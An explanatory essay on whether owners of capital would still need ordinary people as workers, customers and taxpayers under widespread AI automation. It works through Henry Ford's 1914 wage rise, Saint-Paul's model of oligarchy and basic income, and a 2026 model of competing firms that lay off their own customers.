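# Whether owners still need the rest of society once machines do the work

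## What owners need from other people, and the argument in outline

Most adults live by selling their work. A much smaller group, the owners, live mainly on income from capital such as companies, machines, data centres and land. Owners have always needed other people, and this has given people with little property some power over owners. Economists, political writers and AI developers disagree about how much of that power would remain if AI and robots did most jobs more cheaply than people could.

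In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He added that the balance of power in a democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Leverage here means the ability to get something from others because they would be worse off if they refused. A nurse who threatens to resign has leverage if the hospital cannot fill the post.

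Axios noted that critics accuse Amodei of hyping the product. But the remark about democracy is conditional, so it could be right even if the forecast about jobs is wrong. Amodei repeated the remark in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes democracy as ultimately depending on the economy's need for the population. Ben Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad* (2021) had already predicted that, if certain popular theories of how countries become democratic are right, widespread automation would undo the economic changes that let democracy flourish.

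### Four kinds of dependence

Owners get at least four things from other people: work, purchases, the taxes that pay for order, and armed or political support.

The most direct thing owners need from other people is work. In an undated essay, *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the blogger Borretti points out that lorry drivers can halt an economy by striking and factory workers can halt production by sabotage. Borretti also distinguishes having a job from having leverage, which people who expect AI to create new jobs tend to confuse. If AI ran the farms, factories and lorries, and people moved into podcasting, fitness teaching and craft brewing, everyone might have a job, but nobody's strike would matter much. One objection is that rich countries moved most of their workers into services long ago and stayed democratic. Borretti answers that the remaining material jobs still protect everybody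 else. In France, where services make up about 80% of the economy, strikes in the other 20% can still paralyse the country. Borretti admits to not liking this answer much, because it is hard to falsify.

Owners also need people to buy what they sell. A firm loses money when its customers leave, so customers can put pressure on it by boycotting it, switching to a competitor or not buying at all. This power depends mostly on owners' need for people's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. The paper examines how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover.

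Owners also rely on other people's taxes to help pay for courts, police and land registries, without which property is worth little. Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits over AI, writes in *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026) that the US government got 48% of its 2023 revenue from income taxes and 36% from payroll taxes. The income tax figure overstates how much revenue comes from ordinary workers, since it includes tax on dividends and very large salaries. Payroll taxes, though, are taxes on wages and would shrink with them. A government with another source of money, as some oil states have, depends less on its people's earnings.

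Armed or political support comes from soldiers, police, voters and the many people who just go along with the rules. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that states became more inclusive largely because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. The vote fits a little awkwardly here because it is a legal right, and it constrains owners only as long as officials and police carry out what election winners decide. Borretti allows that democracies might continue out of habit after they stopped needing their voters, but considers that fragile.

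There may be a fifth kind. Workers save through pensions and bank deposits, and those savings help to pay for new machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines a "breakaway surplus" as the saving that capital and artificial labour generate, minus the resources needed to maintain the automated system and keep improving it. Automation depends on savings from wages until this surplus turns positive, after which it finances itself. The paper treats this threshold as separate from that of automated production, so an economy could in principle run without workers' labour and still need their savings.

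These dependences need not disappear together. Software that does office work does not reduce the number of soldiers a government needs. People can also use their leverage only if they can act together. Medieval peasants grew all the food, as Borretti notes, but they were too poor, scattered and illiterate to exploit this.

### Losing a wage and losing an income

People are economically irrelevant when machines do their work so cheaply that employers would pay them less for it than it costs to keep them alive. They may still be competent. If a machine does a day's bookkeeping for two dollars, no employer will pay a person much more than that, which isn't enough to cover the person's food.

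Economists' standard objection here is comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, they are better by different margins at different tasks, so there should be some task at which it pays to use a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts this logic but doubts that it helps. If AI is thousands of times more productive, even small costs of dealing with a human could wipe out the gain, and where some gain remained, the wage might still be very low. So even if comparative advantage leaves people some work, it doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on.

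Losing a wage is still a different thing from losing all purchasing power, which is what a person can buy, wherever the money comes from. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, split disposable income into four parts:

income = returns on capital + wages + earnings from AI services + transfers

The first three are net of tax, and the sum excludes what foreigners own. Full automation pushes the wage term towards zero, but the other terms remain. A retired teacher with a pension fund has purchasing power without working. Everyone would have it too under a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to all, whether or not they work.

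But people hold the non-wage parts unevenly. Everyone has exactly one brain, as Growiec and colleagues put it, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. They cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies, on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Most people would therefore need transfers to replace their wages.

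A transfer restores the purchasing power that came with a wage, but not all the leverage. Shops will compete for the recipient's money. But a worker can withhold work from an employer, and a recipient has nothing comparable to withhold from whoever pays the transfer. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick expects that if AI companies themselves paid the benefits, they could cut off people who criticised them, which a government bound by the First Amendment could not do.

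### The argument in premises, and two replies

Put as briefly as possible, the argument runs:

1. Firms serve those who can pay.
2. Most people can pay because they earn.
3. Machines end the earning.
4. So firms lose their reason to serve most people.

Premise 1 is close to a definition of a commercial firm, with some room for charity and legal duties. Premise 3 is a forecast, and the rest of the dispute is about what would follow if it came true. Premise 2 is the weak point. The conclusion follows only if "because they earn" means "only because they earn", and the four-part sum above has three other terms. Kulveit and colleagues are careful to say "mainly", and they describe a milder outcome in which people stay well off through capital ownership, redistribution or a UBI but lose influence relative to AI systems.

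The conclusion is also narrower than Amodei's because it concerns only shops and manufacturers. To conclude that democracy would fail, one must assume that the state, too, stops needing people's taxes and support, or that owners come to control the state.

One reply is that competition will lead firms to serve poor customers even if no owner cares about them. If machines make bread very cheaply and anyone can set up a bakery, some firm will sell bread at slightly above cost to people with very little money, since a small profit beats none. For this to answer the argument, its defenders would have to show that rival firms won't merge or collude, and that the prices of necessities will fall at least as fast as poor people's incomes. The second is hard to show because bread needs land and energy, which data centres also need. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for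 such resources, making necessities more expensive even while the economy grows quickly. Competition also doesn't help people with no money at all, since they can't buy bread at any price above zero.

The other reply is that the money could come from the state. States have coercive power, meaning they can make people obey by force or the threat of it, and they use it every year to collect taxes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the fear of human disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can direct redistribution towards those who lose their jobs. Borretti goes further in another essay, *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*. He argues that in a war the state would requisition the owners' planes and factories, and that the owners would sue and fail, because the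 rich have far less political power than people suppose.

If Borretti is right, a state can take from owners, but it may not give what it takes to anyone else. A government that can run its factories and its army with machines has lost most of its need for ordinary people too, and Borretti's own essay on disempowerment is about that kind of government. The state reply therefore has to show that the state can compel owners even when they can move their assets abroad or pay for election campaigns. It also has to show that whoever commands the state still has some reason to use that power for people whose work it no longer needs.

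### Two worries that conflict

People who worry about automation often make two conflicting claims. One is that AI corporations are worth little without demand, and that people who have lost their incomes cannot supply it. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, argues this in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026). The other is that owners will manage very well without the rest of us. cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the "who will buy?" question a fallacy, because AI companies can buy from and sell to one another.

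If owners would be ruined without customers, ordinary people keep some leverage, because owners need their spending. Reich relies on this, hoping that AI executives will realise how much they need a public with money. People lose this leverage if owners can do well without customers. Both can't be true of the same owners, yet some writers move from one claim to the other within a few lines. Douglas Rushkoff's *When AIs become consumers* asks how AI billionaires will make money once nobody has a job, then describes their plan to sell to the AIs.

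Both can be partly true. A supermarket chain could fail while a chip-maker prospers. Or the risk of ruin could be high early on, before AI companies have much to sell each other, and fall later. The leverage in the first case is also weaker than it looks, because when all owners share a loss, no single owner may have a reason to pay to prevent it.

### A small economy in numbers

Which worry is closer to the truth depends on where the money goes once it stops going to workers. Three terms help trace it, and a made-up economy illustrates them.

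Suppose workers and owners together produce goods worth 1,000 a year, and workers receive 600 and owners 400. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, is 60%. That is roughly the American figure for most of the past century, though it has been falling. The propensity to consume is the fraction of extra income that a person spends rather than saves. Say it is 0.9 for workers and 0.5 for owners, and that it applies to all of their income. Workers then spend 540 and owners 200, for a total of 740. They save the remaining 260, which firms borrow to build machines and premises. Total spending is 1,000, so everything sells.

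Now suppose machines take over half the paid work, and the labour share drops to 30%. With output unchanged, workers get 300 and owners 700. Workers spend 270 and owners 350, so consumer spending falls by 120 to 620. A shopkeeper who sees sales drop concludes that the economy is running out of customers.

General equilibrium analysis follows money and prices through the whole economy, not just one industry, so it also has to account for the extra 120 in savings, which have risen from 260 to 380. If owners put the extra 120 into new data centres and robots, total spending is still 1,000. If investment stays at 260, firms can't sell everything they make, so they cut output, which reduces incomes and then spending again. Output stops falling at about 684, where saving is back down to 260.

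| | Before | After, if owners invest the extra savings | After, if investment stays at 260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 1,000 | 684 |
| Workers' income | 600 | 300 | 205 |
| Owners' income | 400 | 700 | 479 |
| Consumer spending | 740 | 620 | 424 |
| Investment | 260 | 380 | 260 |

Even in the slump, owners end up with 479, more than the 400 they started with. They would end up with less than 400 only if investment fell below about 217. That could well happen, since a firm with idle machines seldom orders more. But in this economy, a fall in consumer spending leaves owners poorer than before only if investment falls too.

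In the example, output stays fixed or shrinks, but automation might raise it. If the machines also tripled output to 3,000, a 30% share would pay workers 900, which is 50% more than they had at the start. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) analyses the general case for a competitive economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output. It finds that the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker, so a policy that raises labour's share can lower what workers earn. People become economically irrelevant only when their wage falls below the cost of living, and wages can stay well above that level while labour's share shrinks if output grows fast enough.

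## Would owners pay people so as to have customers? Henry Ford in 1914 and a model of 2025

If owners lose money when people can't afford what they sell, owners could give people the money. The usual example is Henry Ford, who in January 1914 more than doubled the minimum pay in his car factory, to five dollars a day. The popular story is that he did it so his workers could buy the cars they built. Econlib, an economics website, quotes a teacher who tells students that the raise let Ford's workers buy Model Ts for the first time, which answered the Marxist complaint that workers can't afford what they make. The site's writer accepts that the workers may have bought the cars, but says it is misleading to suggest this was Ford's motive.

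### The five-dollar day

*Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) reconstructs the episode from company archives and earlier histories. In 1908 the Ford Motor Company had 450 employees, many of them skilled craftsmen, and built 10,607 cars. In 1913 it had about 14,000 employees and built 248,307. Ford had made every car alike and split the work into very small tasks. A student who worked there some years later reported that a new man could master most of them in five to ten minutes.

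Many of the men could not stand the work. In 1913 the company had to hire 50,448 people to keep an average workforce of 13,623, a turnover of 370% in a city where 200% was common. On an ordinary day one worker in ten was absent. The company raised wages by 15% that October and took away the foremen's power to fire people on a whim. Turnover dropped, but seems to have climbed again before the end of the year.

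On January 5, 1914, Ford announced a much bigger change. It would cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raise minimum daily pay for those who qualified from about $2.34 to $5.00. The company called the extra money a share of profits rather than a wage, which left it free to stop paying if business turned bad. Women and most men under 22 did not qualify. From that autumn, workers also needed six months' service. Inspectors from a new Sociological Department visited workers at home and could withhold the extra money from a man who drank too much, gambled or kept an untidy house. According to Ford's personnel manager, 69% of the workforce qualified within six months and 87% after a year.

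### Could the workers' purchases have paid for the raise?

If each of Ford's 13,623 workers had bought a new Model T every year, they would have bought only about 5.5% of the number of cars the company built in 1913. At the 1914 price of $550, those purchases would have brought in $7.5 million a year. The company expected the raise to cost $10 million in 1914, about half its projected profits. Sales to workers would therefore not have covered the raise even if the cars had cost nothing to make. At the company's profit margin of 31% of sales, they would have earned it about $2.3 million.

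Even that overstates how much higher pay added to Ford's sales, since few people buy a car every year and some of the workers would have bought one anyway. On these figures, the Adam Smith Institute's *On Henry Ford and his $5 a day* is right to call the spending power of Ford's workforce "entirely marginal".

The story is more plausible if other employers also raised wages, so that their workers could buy Fords. Something like this eventually happened. Raff and Summers report that by 1928, wages in the car industry were almost 40% higher than in the rest of manufacturing. But Ford had little reason to count on this in 1914. Four days after his announcement, a Detroit newspaper quoted the treasurer of another firm, who expected that men Ford couldn't hire would have to work elsewhere at the prevailing wage. And if higher wages at other firms did help Ford, each firm would do best if the others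 paid them and it did not. For the same reason, competing firms may go ahead with layoffs that hurt them all.

### What Ford got for the money

Ford, or his ghostwriter, wrote that charity had nothing to do with the raise and called it "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made". Paying more than a firm needs to offer to fill its posts can raise profit if people then work harder, stay longer or cause less trouble. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage.

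Raff and Summers conclude that the Ford case broadly supports the theory. The company clearly paid more than it needed to attract workers. A week after the announcement, 12,000 men gathered at the gates in freezing weather, and the police turned a fire hose on them. Turnover fell from 370% in 1913 to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915, and daily absence fell from 10% to 2.5% in a year. Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose by 40% to 70%. Profits rose from $27 million in 1913 to $32 million in 1914 and $40 million in 1915, even though Ford kept cutting the price of the car.

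Lower turnover alone can't explain much of this. The jobs were so easy to learn that Raff and Summers put the cost of training a replacement at about $30. At that cost, the drop in turnover saved about 16 cents per worker per day, or about 6% of what the raise cost. High turnover probably did other damage, such as leaving foremen unsure how many men would come to work. But most of the gain seems to have come from harder work. One production foreman recalled that the managers wanted twice as much work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines".

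It is hard to say how much of this the raise caused. Ford was bringing in new production methods at the same time, and a recession had reached Detroit, which gave people another reason to keep their jobs. Ford may also have enjoyed the fame. *Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (2014), published by The Henry Ford museum, lists philanthropy among the motives that admirers have proposed. Raff and Summers doubt that generosity or vanity could explain an expense of this size, partly because the minority shareholders, some of whom were willing to sue, made no serious objection.

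Raff later moved away from the joint conclusion. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988), he finds the efficiency wage theories implausible in Ford's case and argues instead that Ford was sharing unusually high profits with the workers because they might otherwise have acted together against the company. Such action could easily have disrupted a factory in which each task depended on the one before it.

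On either explanation, Ford paid because he depended on people's work. He wanted them to turn up, keep pace with the line and not stop it. A factory run by robots has no staff turnover or strikes to prevent. So the five-dollar day is good evidence that workers with leverage can get a share of the profits, but very weak evidence that a company will pay people to be its customers.

### The robots that don't buy cars

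The best-known line about machines and customers comes from a story about the Ford Motor Company. In the writer Rutger Bregman's version, published in the *Washington Post* in 2013, Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, was showing the union leader Walter Reuther around a highly automated factory in the 1960s. When Ford asked how Reuther would get the robots to pay union dues, Reuther asked how Ford would get them to buy cars.

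O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, found that Reuther did claim to have had a conversation like this, but in the early 1950s and with someone he described only as a company official or one of the management people. The earliest evidence O'Toole found comes from a union conference on automation in November 1954. By 1956, *Time* was calling the exchange one of automation's most widely told legends and setting it in Ford's Cleveland engine plant, with an unnamed executive. The grandson and the 1960s date therefore look like later additions. The original conversation may well have happened, though the evidence for it seems to be Reuther's own word.

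The joke doesn't quite work as a reply to one carmaker, because Ford didn't need the machines in Cleveland, or the men they replaced, to buy its cars as long as somebody did. Reuther's serious argument was about the whole economy. In 1955 he warned Congress about automation, and Time's *AUTOMATION* reports his example of an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that once took 117. In *Peace, Freedom, Social Justice*, a Toronto speech that October, Reuther (1955) said that people would share in the new abundance only if purchasing power grew along with productive power.

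Reuther did not expect the carmakers to arrange this out of concern for their sales. In the same speech he said managers had scoffed at the idea of a guaranteed annual wage. His union then won the principle, in contracts that he said covered more than a million workers, because its members could strike.

### Saint-Paul's model

Ford was one employer among many. The owners of all the large companies together might have a stronger reason to pay for customers, because money people spend anywhere comes back to one of them. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025), Gilles Saint-Paul of the Paris School of Economics works out when they would pay. He mentions Ford's higher wages as an example of a business taking on a cost for its own benefit.

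In the model, goods have a fixed order of need, and people buy only one unit of each, in that order, until their money runs out. A poor person might stop at bread, soap and shoes, while a richer one goes on to a washing machine and a holiday. Extra income therefore brings customers to the makers of more expensive goods but none to the makers of bread, who already sell to everybody.

There are two ways to make each good. Anyone can use the old one, which takes a fixed amount of raw labour, meaning work that needs no training. The modern method takes less raw labour per unit, but the firm must also employ skilled staff to run it, however much or little it sells. For each good, one owner controls the modern method. That owner charges exactly what the good costs to make the old way, because at any higher price the old-style producers would take the business. An owner's profit before tax is therefore:

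profit = customers × (old unit cost − new unit cost) − pay of skilled staff

With too few customers, the margin doesn't cover the skilled staff's pay, and the modern method isn't worth using. But skilled staff earn more than other people, so they are the ones who can afford the costlier goods. For example, managers at the soap company buy washing machines, which helps keep the washing-machine company in business.

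AI then replaces the skilled staff. Each owner saves the staff's wages, which looks like pure gain from inside one company. But with no demand for skill, everybody's income falls to what unskilled labour earns. The soap company and the washing-machine company both have lower costs now, but only the soap company still has customers, since it sells to everyone.

Saint-Paul gives the owners all the political power so that any help for the public has to raise the profits of at least some owners. If workers could vote, they would tax profits just to get the money, and skilled workers would ban AI to protect their pay. The owners can either allow AI and tax profits to pay for a basic income, or block AI and so keep skilled staff in work, which Saint-Paul calls post-Fordism.

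### A worked example

In this example, each person earns 1 from raw labour. The old method costs 1 per unit and the modern one costs 0.5. Saint-Paul treats goods as points along a continuous line, so "1.33 goods" means a range of goods a third longer than "1 good". All totals are per person.

With AI and no tax, people spend their income of 1 on one unit of the good. Owners make 0.5 on each unit, so their total profit is 0.5.

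Now let the government take half of all profits and share the money out equally. The first round of tax raises 0.25. People spend it on goods they couldn't afford before, which creates new profits, and the government taxes those as well. To find where this ends, write *l* for income from raw labour, *z* for the transfer, *t* for the tax rate, *c* for the old unit cost, *d* for the new unit cost and *n* for the number of goods each person buys. People spend everything they have, and the transfer equals the tax on profits:

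n = (l + z) / c

z = t × (c − d) × n

Putting the second line into the first gives:

n = l / (c − t × (c − d))

With a tax of 50%, *n* is 1 / 0.75, or 1.33, and the transfer is 0.33. Profits before tax are 0.67, of which owners keep 0.33.

Comparing this with blocking AI requires adding some skilled people to the example. Suppose that without AI, half the population has skills and earns 1.33 instead of 1, and that each firm spends 0.125 on skilled staff. These figures are invented, but they satisfy Saint-Paul's equations.

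| | AI blocked | AI, no tax | AI, 50% profit tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced goods | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Who can buy the costlier goods | Skilled half | Only owners | Everyone |
| Transfer per person | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Net profit per necessity | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Net profit per costlier good | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total net profit | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Necessities here are the goods that people can afford on raw labour income alone, and the costlier goods are those priced between 1 and 1.33.

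A maker of necessities such as soap does best with AI and no tax. Everyone already buys soap, so a transfer adds no customers, and the tax halves the profit. A maker of costlier goods does better with the tax and transfer, because without the transfer it would have no mass market and so no profit there to tax.

Owners as a class lose from the tax. They pay 0.33, but the extra spending raises their profits before tax by only 0.17, because half the price of each good goes on making it. Saint-Paul (2024) gives the general rule in slides for an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchy*: a dollar given to people can't produce more than a dollar of extra profit. In this example it produces 50 cents. The figure rises as production gets cheaper, and if the new unit cost were zero, owners would get back exactly what they had paid. In this model, automation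 can therefore make a basic income cheap for owners as a class, but not profitable.

In the example, some owners gain, but only because makers of necessities pay three quarters of the tax. Those makers get no new customers in return.

### One decisive owner, or lobbying by all

What happens next depends on how the owners settle their disagreement, and Saint-Paul tries two rules.

Under the first rule, a single decisive owner sets the policy, much as the median voter does in theories of elections. If this owner makes a necessity, there is AI but no basic income. If the owner makes something costlier, the tax will be just high enough to give people a basic income with which they can afford that product. The maker of the good at position 1.2 on the line would choose a tax of 33%, and the maker of the good at 1.33 would choose 50%.

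That works only if the state can collect the tax. If it can't take more than 30% of profits, the maker of good 1.2 has no mass market under AI at any possible tax rate, and would rather block AI and sell to the skilled half of the population. If the state can collect enough, a basic income is better for the owner because it costs less than keeping all those skilled people on the payroll. Saint-Paul proves this for an economy with two levels of skill. With many levels, it has been proved for owners at either end of the range, and a numerical search found no exceptions in the middle.

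Saint-Paul gives another argument for blocking AI in a footnote. A firm may be able to dodge a tax on profits, but if it needs skilled staff, it can't produce without paying them. A ban on AI therefore commits owners to paying people in a way that a promised basic income does not. It preserves workers' leverage as well as their income, but this helps only if the ban is harder to dodge than the tax.

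The second rule is lobbying. Each owner offers the government money for a particular decision, and the government, which cares only about the money, picks the decision with the highest total offer. Saint-Paul shows that the policy with the highest combined profit for owners wins. In the table, that policy is AI with no tax. Compared with that, a 50% tax would cost the makers of necessities 0.25 in total and earn the makers of costlier goods 0.08. The first group can easily outbid the second, so the tax and the basic income are both zero.

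The alliances change if something else sets the tax rate, such as popular pressure that even a bought government can't ignore. Makers of necessities would then compare a heavily taxed AI economy with one without AI. In the example, if they expect a tax above about 29%, they will pay to keep AI blocked, while makers of costlier goods may lobby to allow it. An effective public campaign for a basic income could therefore lead owners to get AI banned. People would receive no transfer, but half of them would keep their skilled jobs.

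These results assume that owners care only about profit. If they also get a fixed benefit from having a business, such as social standing, the makers of costlier goods will pay more to stay in business. Saint-Paul finds that lobbying can then keep AI out regardless of the expected tax.

In Saint-Paul's model everyone has work, so the rule about the dollar does not necessarily hold in other economies. In a slump, extra spending can put idle machines and people back to work. If the government in the earlier slump example, where output fell to 684, takes 10 from owners and gives it to workers, the extra spending raises output by about 10.5. Owners receive 7.4 of that, so they are still 2.6 worse off. But if better sales persuade firms to raise investment by more than about 1.4, owners as a class gain by paying for customers.

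### What happens when raw labour stops earning

In Saint-Paul's model, AI replaces only skilled workers. Everyone can still sell raw labour, and production still needs it, so nobody is economically irrelevant. Skilled workers lose the extra pay for their skills but keep a basic wage.

The model also treats the owners' own purchases as negligible, which is true in a rather particular sense. There are very few owners, and they spread their spending over an endless range of goods, so they never buy enough of any one good to make mass production worthwhile. In total they buy a lot. With AI and no tax, making the necessities takes half of all raw labour in the example. The other half makes things for the owners by the old method. A 50% tax reduces the owners' half to a third, and the labour this frees goes into goods for everyone else. (In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a model of competing firms,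 owners' own spending narrows the gap that lost wages leave in demand but does not close it.)

The model also keeps prices high by assuming that only the existing owner of each modern method can use AI with it, so no newcomer can undercut them. If anyone could use it, competition would push the price in the example from 1 towards 0.5, and people could buy 2 goods with their wages, without a transfer. Saint-Paul rules this out so that fear of new competitors can't be an owner's reason for wanting to block AI.

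The wage matters most for the question of leverage, because the transfer depends on it. In the formulas above, both the number of goods and the transfer are proportional to *l*, the income from raw labour. With a 50% tax the transfer is always a third of that income:

| Income from raw labour | Transfer at 50% tax | Goods each person can buy | Owners' total net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
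| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 | 0.0033 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher tax doesn't solve this, because the tax falls on profits from sales to the public, and there are no such profits if the public has no money to begin with. Even if the government took all profits, the transfer in the example would only match what people earned, so if they earned nothing, they would receive nothing. Cheaper production would make the transfer a larger multiple of earnings, but it would still shrink to nothing as earnings did.

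This limit lies at the edge of the model and shouldn't be treated as a forecast. Saint-Paul measures all prices in units of the raw wage, so the wage can't fall, and the table instead shows what happens as people have less labour to sell. Since labour makes everything in this economy, including the owners' luxuries, the owners end up with nothing too. An economy full of capable robots, by contrast, could produce a great deal without anyone's labour, and its owners might make large profits by selling to one another. A government could tax those profits and pay everyone a basic income, but the owners would no longer need the recipients as customers.

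## Competing firms that lay off their own customers: a model from 2026

In Saint-Paul's model, each owner has a monopoly on the modern way of making one good, but most real firms have rivals that sell much the same thing. Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University published a model of competing firms, *The AI Layoff Trap*, in March 2026 and revised it in June. In their model, firms keep replacing workers even when they can all see that the layoffs are shrinking their own market, and every firm can end up with lower profits than if all of them had held back.

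Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that real firms already foresee this outcome. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

### One firm's saving and everyone's lost sales

The model has *N* identical firms selling the same product. Each firm has the same number of tasks, with one worker on each, and chooses what fraction of them to hand over to AI. The AI does a task exactly as well as the worker did, so output stays the same and only costs change. If a worker costs *w* per task and the AI costs *c*, each automated task saves:

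s = w − c

Firms automate the easy tasks first. Once a firm has automated a fraction *α* of its tasks, adapting AI to the next task costs an extra *kα*, where *k* measures how hard the technology is to integrate.

The workers are also customers. They spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's product. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction *η* of the old wage, through a new job or government support, and lose the rest. So each automated task costs the industry this much in sales:

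ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

In the basic version of the model, owners buy none of the product. Other customers buy it, and layoffs don't affect their spending. Firms still sell everything they make, but the price drops when people have less to spend.

Because the firms are identical, each takes 1/*N* of the industry's revenue. A firm that automates a task therefore keeps the whole saving *s* but bears only ℓ/*N* of the lost sales. Its rivals bear the rest. Economists call this loss, which one firm imposes on others by cutting its wage bill, a demand externality.

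A firm keeps automating as long as the next task adds to its own profit, which means until s − ℓ/N − kα reaches zero. That gives the rate each firm chooses:

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If all the firms set one rate together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop earlier, at:

α = (s − ℓ) / k

Both rates have to lie between 0 and 100%. The gap between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as neither is at 0 or 100%.

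### Seven firms in numbers

Suppose a worker earns $1 per task and AI does the same task for 30 cents. Workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30% of a lost wage. There are seven firms, and *k* is 1. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions in some of their charts as illustrations, not as estimates for a real industry.

Each automated task saves 70 cents and costs the industry 35 cents in sales (half of the 70 cents that the worker doesn't recover). The firm that automates the task loses only 5 of those 35 cents, so it keeps automating until the next task would cost 65 cents to integrate, which happens at 65% of tasks. The seven firms together would do best to stop at 35%.

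If all firms automate at the same rate *α*, each firm's profit per task changes by (s − ℓ)α − kα²/2 compared with no automation. At 35% automation, this is a gain of 6.1 cents. At 65%, the gain is only 1.6 cents, because the firms have automated tasks where AI was expensive to install and have lost more sales. Workers' total income falls to 75.5% of its old level at 35% automation and to 54.5% at 65%.

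It wouldn't help for one firm to hold back. The table shows its change in profit per task, in cents, again compared with no automation by anyone:

| | Other six automate 35% | Other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | 6.1 | −2.9 |
| This firm automates 65% | 10.6 | 1.6 |

The firm earns 4.5 cents more by choosing 65%, whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Even a firm that foresees the whole outcome has no reason to choose differently.

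The workers lose much more than the owners. If each firm has one unit of work and outside customers spend 10 in total (the figure in the paper's charts), profits are about 4.5% lower at the 65% rate than at the 35% rate, while workers' income is 28% lower. In this example, the owners are still slightly better off than if nobody had automated.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The owners do worse in a version of the model where AI costs nothing to integrate (*k* = 0). Every task is then equally easy to automate, so a firm automates either everything or nothing.

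Suppose also that AI costs 70 cents per task instead of 30, which makes it only slightly cheaper than people. Automating a task now saves 30 cents and costs the industry 35 cents in sales. If no firm automates, profits don't change. If all seven do, each loses 5 cents per task. But one firm automating alone would gain 25 cents, and one firm holding out while the other six automated would lose 30. So all seven automate and end up poorer than before.

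This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would do better if none defected. Even if the firms all recognized this and agreed to hold back, each would still earn more by breaking the agreement.

The dilemma arises in this pure form only if AI saves less per task than the industry loses in sales. At the earlier price of 30 cents, and with no integration costs, full automation would raise every firm's profits by 35 cents per task, so the owners would benefit whatever happened to the workers.

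### More rivals and better machines

A monopolist loses all the sales that its own layoffs destroy, so it stops at the rate that is best for profits. The more firms there are, the smaller each one's share of the damage:

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Profit gain per task, in cents | Workers' income, % of old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6 | 63.3 |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6 | 54.5 |
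| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51.0 |

With very many firms, competition wipes out the whole gain from automation. This doesn't make monopoly good for the public, because the model fixes output, so its monopolist can't produce less and charge more the way monopolists usually do.

Letting firms enter and leave the market doesn't remove the problem either. In one version of the model with no integration costs, the number of firms stays small because one more entrant would trigger full automation, and the newcomer couldn't then recover its entry costs. No firm automates, but the existing firms keep large profits because the threat of automation keeps new rivals out.

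If AI improves only by getting cheaper, the automation rate firms choose and the rate that is best for them rise by the same amount, so the gap stays the same until one of them reaches 100%. If AI also produces more per task than a person, firms have another reason to automate, because a firm with more output than its rivals takes a larger share of sales. But when all firms expand equally, no firm's share grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place.

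The effect can be large. With seven firms and outside spending of 10, AI that produced 10% more per task would push automation from 65% to about 78%, while the most profitable rate would stay at 35%. Each firm would earn about 3 cents less per task than if nobody had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas admit that their measure of the loss leaves out the benefit to buyers, who would get more goods for their money.

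### What would change a firm's decision

The paper compares six remedies. To slow the race, a policy has to change what a firm gains from automating one more task. The table applies each of them to the seven firms:

| Policy | Rate firms choose | Best rate for profits | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income from general revenue | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
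| Retraining that doubles recovered wages to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Workers receive all the profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Six of the seven firms agree on a rate | 40% (members) | 35% | 5 |
| Tax of 30 cents per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A universal basic income doesn't change a firm's incentive to automate another task. People receive it whether or not they have jobs, so it adds the same amount to sales either way. It raises living standards and profits, but the higher profits may attract more firms, which increases automation.

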